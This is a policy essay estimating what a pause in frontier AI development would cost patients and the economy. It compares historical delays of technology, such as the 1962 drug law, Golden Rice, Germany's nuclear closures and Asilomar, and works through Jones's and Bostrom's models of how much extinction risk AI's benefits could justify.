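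Phase 3 alone takes one to four years, and phase 2 can take two years. The FDA's review of zasocitinib adds about six months, even on a priority track. Manufacturers then have to produce enough of the drug, although they can prepare during the trials if they are willing to risk money on a drug that may fail.

At zasocitinib's pace, a treatment that reaches patients by September 2031 must have existed by about 2025. The early end of Amodei's range therefore looks unachievable for most major diseases, unless regulators shorten trials drastically or he means only the discovery of cures. The late end is less implausible, but AI would have to find good candidates for most major diseases by about 2030. Even if trials took just as long, better candidates would help because more of them would pass. If the phase 2 pass rate doubled from 33% to 66%, twice as many drugs would reach patients.

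### How much of a pause reaches patients

A one-year pause in AI development would matter to patients even if trials take most of a decade, because a trial cannot start until researchers have a drug to test.

Suppose that stronger AI would lead researchers to a cure in January 2033, five years before they would have found it otherwise. Trials and approval then take eight years, so patients get the cure in January 2041. If a one-year pause postpones the discovery to January 2034, patients get the cure in January 2042, a full year later. If trials and approval took five years instead, patients would get the cure three years earlier in both cases, but the pause would still delay it by a year.

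If hospitals had no room for another trial until October 2033, the pause would delay patients' access to the drug by only three months. Without the pause, the drug would wait nine months for a trial and reach patients in October 2041. With the pause, the trial could start as soon as researchers found the drug, and patients would get it in January 2042. The other nine months of the pause would replace time that the drug would have spent waiting anyway.

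| Case | Drug found | Trials begin | Patients get the drug | Delay from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January 2033 | January 2033 | January 2041 | None |
| One-year pause | January 2034 | January 2034 | January 2042 | One year |
| Twenty-year halt | January 2038, without stronger AI | January 2038 | January 2046 | Five years |
| No pause, no trial places until October 2033 | January 2033 | October 2033 | October 2041 | None |
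| One-year pause, no trial places until October 2033 | January 2034 | January 2034 | January 2042 | Three months |

If the disease kills 500,000 people a year, the one-year pause leads to 500,000 deaths in the first version and 125,000 in the second. These figures assume stronger AI would certainly find the cure. If the chance were 20%, the expected deaths would be 100,000 and 25,000.

The twenty-year halt delays the drug by five years, because ordinary research finds it in 2038 anyway. That delay would mean 2.5 million deaths from this disease, a quarter of the ten million in the earlier calculation, which assumed that every day of restraint delayed the treatment by a day. The assumption is reasonable for a short pause with no queue, but it greatly overstates the harm of a long halt if scientists could eventually find the cure without stronger AI. For a disease they would never cure without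 it, the assumption would hold for the full twenty years.

Nobody knows how much of the waiting during a pause would have happened anyway. If AI finds promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, queues for trials will probably grow, and a pause in discovery would then harm patients less. Researchers could also make some progress with existing models while they waited for better ones.

### Mathematics

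AI has made faster progress in mathematics, where checking an answer takes far less time than a drug trial. In October 2026 OpenAI published a model's results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, and estimates very roughly that each cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

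The practical benefits will take longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he had no doubt that some of them would become useful once mathematicians understood the ideas in them.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of discovery rates, found uneven acceleration even before those results. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, such as the speed of solving standard optimisation problems, showed no clear acceleration. AI companies may be keeping some improvements in efficiency secret. A newly found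 flaw is also a mixed benefit, since it helps defenders only if they repair it before attackers use it.

The benefits of stronger models can be real and arrive quickly, as they have in mathematics. As late as April 2025, according to the same survey, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that language models had not, as far as he knew, made a single new discovery. If developers had then stopped training for a year, most of the results of 2026 would probably have come about a year later. The loss of lives or money would have been small so far, because hardly anyone has put those results to use.

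A year's pause starting now would postpone any proofs the next models could produce, but mathematicians could keep working with current models, which have already produced hundreds of new proofs for them to understand and apply.

### Software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured more directly how much of AI's speed reaches customers in software, which they call by far the most advanced application of generative AI. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same period might have been using it privately.

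Code-completion tools raised the number of changes programmers saved by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180%. But with all three, programmers worked on only about 50% more projects and released only about 30% more software. New apps became more common in most of the four large app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

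Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the shrinkage to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. For a single stage in which code and human effort count equally, it gives the formula

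output = [(*x*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3),

where *x* is the amount of code and *h* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. If AI raises *x* to 2.8 and people work no harder, output rises by 24%. If AI could write unlimited code, output would still rise by only 26%.

But stronger models might take over the reviewing as well. That would raise *h* too, and output could grow much faster.

The 30% gain comes from existing tools, so it would remain during a pause in training, and other programmers could still adopt them. It amounts to about 7% a year from 2022 to 2026. If newer tools would have kept adding to the gain at that rate, a year's pause would make the developers who use them lose roughly 7% of a year's releases. The figure could be too low if AI progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei reports, or too high as a measure of public benefit if people barely use the extra apps.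 The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most.

### Who would gain and who bears the risk

A catastrophe caused by AI would harm people everywhere, including those who had never used AI, but the benefits would spread less evenly. A new medicine goes first to countries whose regulators have approved it and whose health systems or patients can pay for it. American and European regulators are reviewing zasocitinib, while the large trial of rentosertib is taking place only in China. Someone in a poor country might face the same risk of extinction as a rich patient but get the cure ten years later or not at all. AI companies can earn money from a model long before it leads to any cures.

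The harm from delay also depends on age and health. Bostrom points out that the elderly and the gravely ill have less time to wait for treatments. A healthy 25-year-old is more likely to survive a delay and would lose more years of life in a catastrophe. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours developing superintelligence sooner. That argument is convincing only if the worst off would receive the treatments, which is doubtful for the poorest unless somebody else pays.

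In the example above, the pause would harm people who would otherwise have been cured in 2041, many of whom are healthy today. Their deaths matter as much as those of today's patients, but a patient diagnosed in 2026 with a disease that kills within four years would die before the cure arrived, with or without the pause. A campaigner who says that a pause would kill today's dying patients therefore needs to show that stronger AI could save them in time.

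Governments could make the distribution fairer by committing in advance to pay for wide access to new treatments. A decision to develop AI quickly would then be easier to justify to everyone who shares the risk.

### Counting too many deaths, or none

Bostrom notes that without superintelligence 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Stronger AI would not prevent all of these deaths, and some people die of treatable conditions because treatment never reaches them. Suppose that stronger AI had a 50% chance of succeeding in medicine, that success would prevent 40% of deaths, and that a pause delayed the benefits to patients by 50% of its length. A year's pause would then lead to about 6 million deaths, a tenth of the full figure. These percentages are only illustrative, but attributing all 62 million deaths to the pause implicitly assumes that all three are 100%.

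Counting only proven benefits is the opposite error. No AI-discovered drug has FDA approval, but a drug discovered with 2025 models has hardly had time to complete its trials. The lack of approvals is therefore weak evidence about what stronger models could do.

Patients who die because a cure is delayed belong in the calculation, even if delaying a cure is less wrong than causing a disease. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Some people would leave out the lost benefits because they think a government that delays a cure merely fails to help patients. But a government that forbids willing researchers to build a medical tool is more like someone who stops a surgeon from operating than someone who never trained as a surgeon.

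## What earlier delays of technology cost and what they prevented

Any figure for the deaths an AI pause would cause is a forecast. Past restraints on technology have ended, so researchers can measure what happened. But to work out the harm a delay caused, they also have to estimate what would have happened without it, and most disputes about these cases are about that estimate.

### Medicines after 1962

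Before 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new drug had to show the FDA that the drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. Drug amendments passed that year removed the deadline, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and made companies prove that each drug worked. Critics later called the resulting slowdown the "drug lag".

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients lost because of the 1962 drug law. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model from the years before the law, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later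 period, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71.

He then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. By his calculation, Americans lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. On pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribed, the law saved Americans about $139 million on useless drugs. The saving fell to $56 million once he allowed for doctors gradually abandoning drugs that didn't work. Overall, the law resembled a tax of 5–10% on everything Americans spent on medicines.

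The fall in the number of new drugs is well documented, but its cause and value are less certain. The model rests on only 15 years of data, and the law followed the thalidomide disaster, which would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law.

Peltzman's figure for waste is probably too low. By 1984, the FDA's check of older medicines against the new standard had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. Peltzman had measured waste only among new chemical entities, though he acknowledged that the American Medical Association's sharpest criticism was of combination products, which mixed existing drugs and were far more numerous.

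This paper also leaves out the law's effect on drug safety. Peltzman wrote that the law looked worse when his larger study took unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs into account. But delaying a drug can also protect patients. British doctors began prescribing the heart drug practolol in 1970, while American patients could not get it. A few years later its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens.

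### Golden Rice and the date it was ready

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice containing beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that India lost at least 1.4 million life years because of ten years of delay from 2002.

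The 1.4 million figure counts disability-adjusted life years, not deaths. This measure adds the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, with the latter weighted by how bad the condition is. Wesseler and Zilberman used the pessimistic scenario from an earlier Indian study, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these years annually, or roughly 9% of the harm that vitamin A deficiency does in India. A ten-year delay would therefore lose 2.04 million years, which they reduced to 1.42 million by giving later years less weight.

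They also estimated how large the government's worries must have been to make waiting reasonable. Waiting has an option value, meaning that a government gains something by keeping its choice open until it knows more. Let *N* be the net benefit of introducing the rice at once, μ the discount rate, *h* the yearly rate at which the government expects its doubts to be settled, and *q* the chance that the doubts prove unfounded. Waiting is better if the feared cost exceeds

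*G* = *N* × [μ + (1 − *q*)*h*] / (μ + *h*).

With *N* at $2.76 billion, μ at about 3%, *h* at 0.1 (an average wait of ten years) and *q* at 0.5, *G* comes to $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over the decade. Wesseler and Zilberman treat *G* as a measure of how powerful the rice's opponents were. But they inferred it from the delay itself. Poor harvests could have caused the same delay, and the formula would then have given the same number.

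The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists had held up Golden Rice and pointed instead to poor harvests, according to *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, from Washington University in St. Louis. Protesters destroyed one of the many test plots in 2013. The rice had not succeeded in the Philippine plots where the leading research took place, and by 2016 nobody had submitted it to the country's regulator. Stone wrote in *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, from the same university, that even the best varieties yielded less than otherwise identical rice.

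*No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) reports that the two men later called it "silly" to claim that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002. They added that the Philippines had halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency through ordinary nutrition programmes. Many of the families at risk there have no land to plant rice on.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation caused some of the technical difficulties. Regulators separately approve each "event", meaning a single insertion of the new genes. Developing many versions in parallel was therefore very expensive, so breeders chose one and crossed it into local varieties. Wesseler and Zilberman added that their estimate was for India, where other programmes had not solved the problem.

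This is a good explanation of part of the delay, but breeders' hopes are weak evidence that the rice would have been ready on time. If lighter regulation would have produced a usable crop in 2010, the two-year delay up to 2012 caused the loss of about 408,000 undiscounted life years, a fifth of the original figure. The case against regulation became stronger later. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit on precautionary grounds in 2024, after farmers had begun growing the rice.

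Sunstein has remarked that the old examples for maximin no longer hold up well, and Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops is one of them. Golden Rice is also a warning to people who estimate the harm done by restraining AI. They can easily start counting deaths from the day someone hopes to have a cure, but patients lose nothing until the day they could actually have had it.

### Closing reactors in Germany and Japan

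After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut down roughly half of its nuclear capacity within the year. Because the reactors were already working, the losses from shutting them down are much easier to estimate than the losses from delaying Golden Rice, which depend on when the rice would have been ready.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output with and without the phase-out. The data ran from 2010 to 2019, and the team allowed for faster investment in renewable energy (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal plants and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The closures cost €3–8 billion a year, mainly because of deaths from the extra air pollution.

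Larger estimates still circulate. The 2019 draft of the same research gave a cost of $12.2 billion and about 1,100 deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The economists lowered the cost before publication, so the draft's deaths figure can't be assumed to be their final result. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) puts the total at 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year since 2011. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, so its estimate deserves less weight than the published study's.

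Deschenes writes that the benefits of closure, fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, are hard to quantify. The benefit from fewer accidents can be roughly estimated. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on the largest scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. If ten closed German reactors carried this average risk, closing them removed a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, that reduction would justify spending €0.5 billion a year, a sixth of the lowest estimate of what Germany paid. At that estimate, the closures would break even only if an accident cost €3 trillion. Including the cost of storing waste would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

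Most of the harm came from coal. If Germany had closed its coal plants before its reactors, it could still have phased out nuclear power and avoided many of the deaths.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities studied, and concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident had.

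The abstract of the revised version leaves out that comparison, which is fragile. Radiation from Fukushima has killed very few people, but many old and sick people died during and after the evacuation. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,000 deaths related to the disaster. If these deaths are blamed on the accident, it killed at least as many people as the price rise did in those cities. But if the authorities evacuated too many people, some of the same deaths were caused by excessive caution. The estimate also assumes that nothing else about the years after a huge earthquake made cold weather deadlier in the places where prices rose most.

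### Four products that people allowed for too long

Caution about thalidomide in the United States prevented a great deal of harm, and patients lost little by waiting because other sedatives were available. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale. Fewer than twenty affected children were born there, most of them to women whose doctors had received samples for experimental use.

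Both sides of the argument about drug regulation cite this case. It shows how much harm a regulator can prevent by insisting on evidence. But as Peltzman points out, Kelsey acted under the old law, so her success is a poor argument for the stricter law that followed.

Asbestos did its damage far more slowly. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, traces the warnings back to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in clean-up and compensation costs.

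In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was plausible but unproven. This makes asbestos a good example in favor of precaution, but the estimate relies on hindsight. Dutch officials at the time had many plausible, unproven dangers to consider. To judge a policy of acting on such warnings fairly, we would also have to count the losses from acting on the ones that turned out to be wrong.

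The second volume covers leaded petrol. Doctors told a US government conference in 1925 that the lead in petrol could slowly poison the public, but American drivers could still buy leaded petrol for their cars until the end of 1995. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. The estimate combined blood tests with records of petrol use and earlier research on lead and intelligence. Some of the lead in those blood tests came from paint and water pipes, so petrol did not cause the whole loss.

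Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, came closest to causing a global disaster. Chemists predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulates a world without any limits, which loses two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The simulation assumes that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year for decades. People would surely have reacted at some point as the sunlight became more dangerous, so the result is better evidence of how bad the danger was than of what would have happened.

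| Product | Early warning | Main restriction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1960, nerve damage in patients | 1961, withdrawal in West Germany and Britain | About 1 |
| CFCs | 1974, prediction of ozone loss | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, doctors' testimony | 1996, US ban for road vehicles | 71 |
| Asbestos | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1999, full British ban | 101 |

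Restrictions came fastest where the harm was easy to see and trace. Thalidomide's effects were obvious at birth, while mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone breathes in asbestos dust. CFCs are an encouraging exception, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The largest manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, which helped.

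### How often the alarm was false

A book of ignored warnings that came true cannot show how often warnings come true. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this problem in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, drawing on research Hansen and two colleagues published in 2007. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They examined each case and judged only four to be real false alarms, in which regulators had acted against a danger that later evidence showed to be absent or minor.

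The four cases were the US swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungal disease of American maize. In the swine flu campaign, health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave several hundred of them a paralysing nerve disorder.

The count is a useful answer to anyone who recites a long list of needless scares. Critics of regulation had every reason to choose their best examples, yet only four of the 88 warnings they called false alarms were found to be false. The count doesn't show how often warnings in general prove false, because the researchers would have needed a list of all the warnings that led to regulation to calculate that rate.

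Their categories also made false alarms hard to find. They excluded cases in which the evidence was still unsettled, though a harmless product can stay in that category for ever because nobody can prove it harmless. They also excluded cases in which a precaution reduced one danger but created another, and they treated an alarm as genuine if the risk was real, even if the harm from the response far outweighed the benefit. By these standards, Germany's nuclear closures would not count as a false alarm, since reactors can have accidents, and Golden Rice might count as unsettled. Two of the best-known examples of harmful restraint would therefore leave the total at four.

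The list also leaves out products that nobody developed because approval looked too expensive. Critics could not have nominated Peltzman's missing drugs, for example, because nobody can identify them.

### Seven months without certain experiments

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that could spread. The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

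As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied with the halt. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The riskiest, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

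The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. New evidence justified the change. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in the human gut. When NIH scientists gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse cancer virus, the mice almost never became infected.

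The seven-month halt probably did patients little harm. The first medicine from the technology, human insulin made by bacteria, reached the American market in 1982. Even if the halt delayed it by the full seven months, diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. The guidelines may have done more harm than the halt, because they slowed some experiments for years.

It is less clear what the pause prevented. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since had endangered public health. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Given what scientists know now, he was probably right that the danger was small. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that showed this, and waiting seven months was a small sacrifice to avoid having to guess.

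Asilomar is a better model for a short pause than for a long halt. The biologists limited particular experiments, had a condition for resuming, and could find out fairly quickly whether their fears were justified. The organisers also kept the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out deliberate misuse and the wider ethics of genetic engineering. A meeting about frontier AI could hardly leave out misuse and ethics.

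### How far the record applies to AI

The harm done by restraint depended heavily on what people used instead. Americans who did without thalidomide had other sedatives, but Germany burned more coal after closing nuclear plants, and many people died from the pollution. If frontier training were halted, people could still use today's models, but patients might have no alternative if only stronger models could help cure their disease.

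How long a rule lasts matters as much as what it forbids. The 1962 drug law has no end date, so any harm it does recurs each year. The scientists at Asilomar replaced a halt with rules, which officials loosened as evidence came in. A proposal to restrain AI is more like the drug law if it has no procedure for loosening its rules in this way.

The harms in the record, however, were all limited or slow enough for people to notice and stop them. Thalidomide injured thousands of children before doctors worked out the cause, but the injuries ended after companies withdrew it. Governments limited CFCs while most of the ozone layer was still intact. An AI catastrophe could not be corrected this way because it would be irreversible. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so its absence from history is very weak evidence that no technology could cause it.

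The older technologies were also easier to study because they changed less. Asbestos was the same mineral in 1965 as in 1898, so each new study added to what people knew about it. Findings about an AI model can be out of date within a year. AI systems are also doing more of the work of building their successors, which neither asbestos nor a nuclear reactor could do. Recombinant bacteria come closest because they can copy themselves, but they do not design improved versions.

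The benefits may also differ in scale. A ban on a drug or crop holds back one product, while slower progress in AI could hold back treatments for many diseases at once. Estimates based on past cases might therefore be too low for both the losses from delaying AI and the harms AI could cause.

The German closures are also easier to judge than a halt in AI, because people could calculate an accident rate from thousands of reactor-years, whereas no such rate is available for AI.

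## Calculating how much risk the benefits could justify

A regulator without an accident rate for AI can still calculate the highest risk that the benefits would justify, and compare it with estimates of the danger, which range from the sceptics' 0.12% to the 10% or more that many researchers give. The economist Charles Jones (2023) made this calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma*, as did Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The highest risk worth taking ranges from below 2% to just under 100%, depending on their assumptions, so the hard part is deciding which assumptions to believe.

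### Growth against extinction

Jones imagines an AI system that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Each year that people use it, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and there is a hazard rate δ, the chance of extinction that year given that it has not happened yet. People choose how many years to use the system, then stop and keep the standard of living they have reached.

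To compare growth with survival, he measures a year of life in units of consumption. A typical estimate values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*(*c*):

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / [*u*′(*c*) × *c*],

where *c* is consumption, *u*(*c*) is the well-being it brings, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from consuming slightly more.

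Another year of use adds *g* to consumption and brings an expected loss of δ × *v*(*c*), measured on the same scale. The higher consumption and the loss of life would both be permanent, so the length of the future cancels out. People should keep using the system as long as

*v*(*c*) < *g*/δ.

Jones sets the growth rate *g* at 10%, five times the usual American rate. If the annual risk δ is 1%, people should go ahead, because they gain 10% of a year's consumption and lose an expected 6% (*g*/δ is 10, which is more than *v* at 6). If δ is 2%, they should never start, because the expected loss rises to 12% and *g*/δ falls to 5. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones says both of his values for δ are "completely made up", and nobody has evidence good enough to tell 1% from 2%.

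If δ is 1%, how long people should continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10. With log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, *v* rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before it reaches 10. That takes 40 years and exposes humanity to a 33% chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for log utility and higher when the value falls faster.

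| Returns to consumption | Final consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, an average American's well-being is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so people would be risking 6 to gain at most 1. With log utility there is no ceiling, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones calls this implication "unappealing", and it is a good reason to prefer the lower rows of the table.

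He also points out that rich people should accept less risk than poor people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to a 4% chance of extinction a year in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. Everyone would face the same risk, so no single threshold is right for everybody.

### Why longer lives change the answer

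In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-off risk when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With γ at 2, growth of 10% a year would justify a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption, available immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ at 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Simple arithmetic explains most of the change. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year and adds this to the 1% death rate, so a life of constant quality is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at full weight. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A gain from 50 to 67 years justifies a risk of up to 25%.

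The ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to extra years of life. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. A regulator who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should therefore reject that risk if AI brings only wealth, but might accept it if AI doubles lifespans. Claims that AI will improve medicine, for which the evidence is still thin, matter far more to this calculation than claims that it will raise economic growth.

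### Bostrom's go/no-go test

In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient rather than to Russian roulette. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him.

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and that launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be less than

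1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom presents the 20-year gain as a very modest assumption, but it is far beyond anything AI has done for patients so far.

The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Later in the paper, Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 is worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. If the gain is only 20 years, the limit is 15%. Much of the apparent disagreement between Bostrom and Jones then disappears.

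| Calculation | Benefit of AI | Highest one-off risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2 | Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Infinite consumption | 7.1% |
| Bostrom's test, future discounted at 3% | 20 more years of life | 15% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Growth of 10% a year, life expectancy of 200 instead of 100 | 29% |
| Bostrom's test, no discounting | 20 more years of life | 33% |
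| Bostrom's test, future discounted at 3% | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 44% |
| Bostrom's test, no discounting | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |

Whether to discount future years of life at all is debatable. A year in 2400 will presumably feel as good to the person living it as a year does now. But as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so most people do not value the extra years equally.

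Every figure in the table compares using AI now with never using it. A patient who would accept a 40% chance of dying in surgery should still wait a month if a much better surgeon will be available then. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, but he leaves this out of his model.

### How long to wait

In his timing models, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. People die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year until the launch. If the launch succeeds, the rate drops to 1/1,400, or 0.07%. He then looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected life, and adds complications one at a time. The waits below assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

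| Version of the model | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People also averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries of extra life count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better quality of life shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Once the benefit is very large, increasing it further hardly changes the wait, which then depends on the chance of living to receive it.

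The best wait is shorter when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, people gain too little from waiting and should launch at once. If it falls by half each year, they should wait 2.6 years, and if it falls by 99%, less than ten months, because most of the safety work is soon done. Bostrom's figure of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year appears to be a mistake, since his own formula gives about 31.

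Much danger remains after these waits. In the last row of the table, where the starting risk is 50%, people launch when the chance that everyone will die is still 21%. They stop waiting because by then too many of them would die before a safer launch, and a person who dies early loses the same 1,400 years whatever the cause.

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by 5% of its current level until the system is built. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause between building the system and using it widely is about nine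 months. If developers could also build the system sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

This is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, which is plausible but nobody has yet measured. It also assumes that developers who raced to build the system will be able to stop when they have it.

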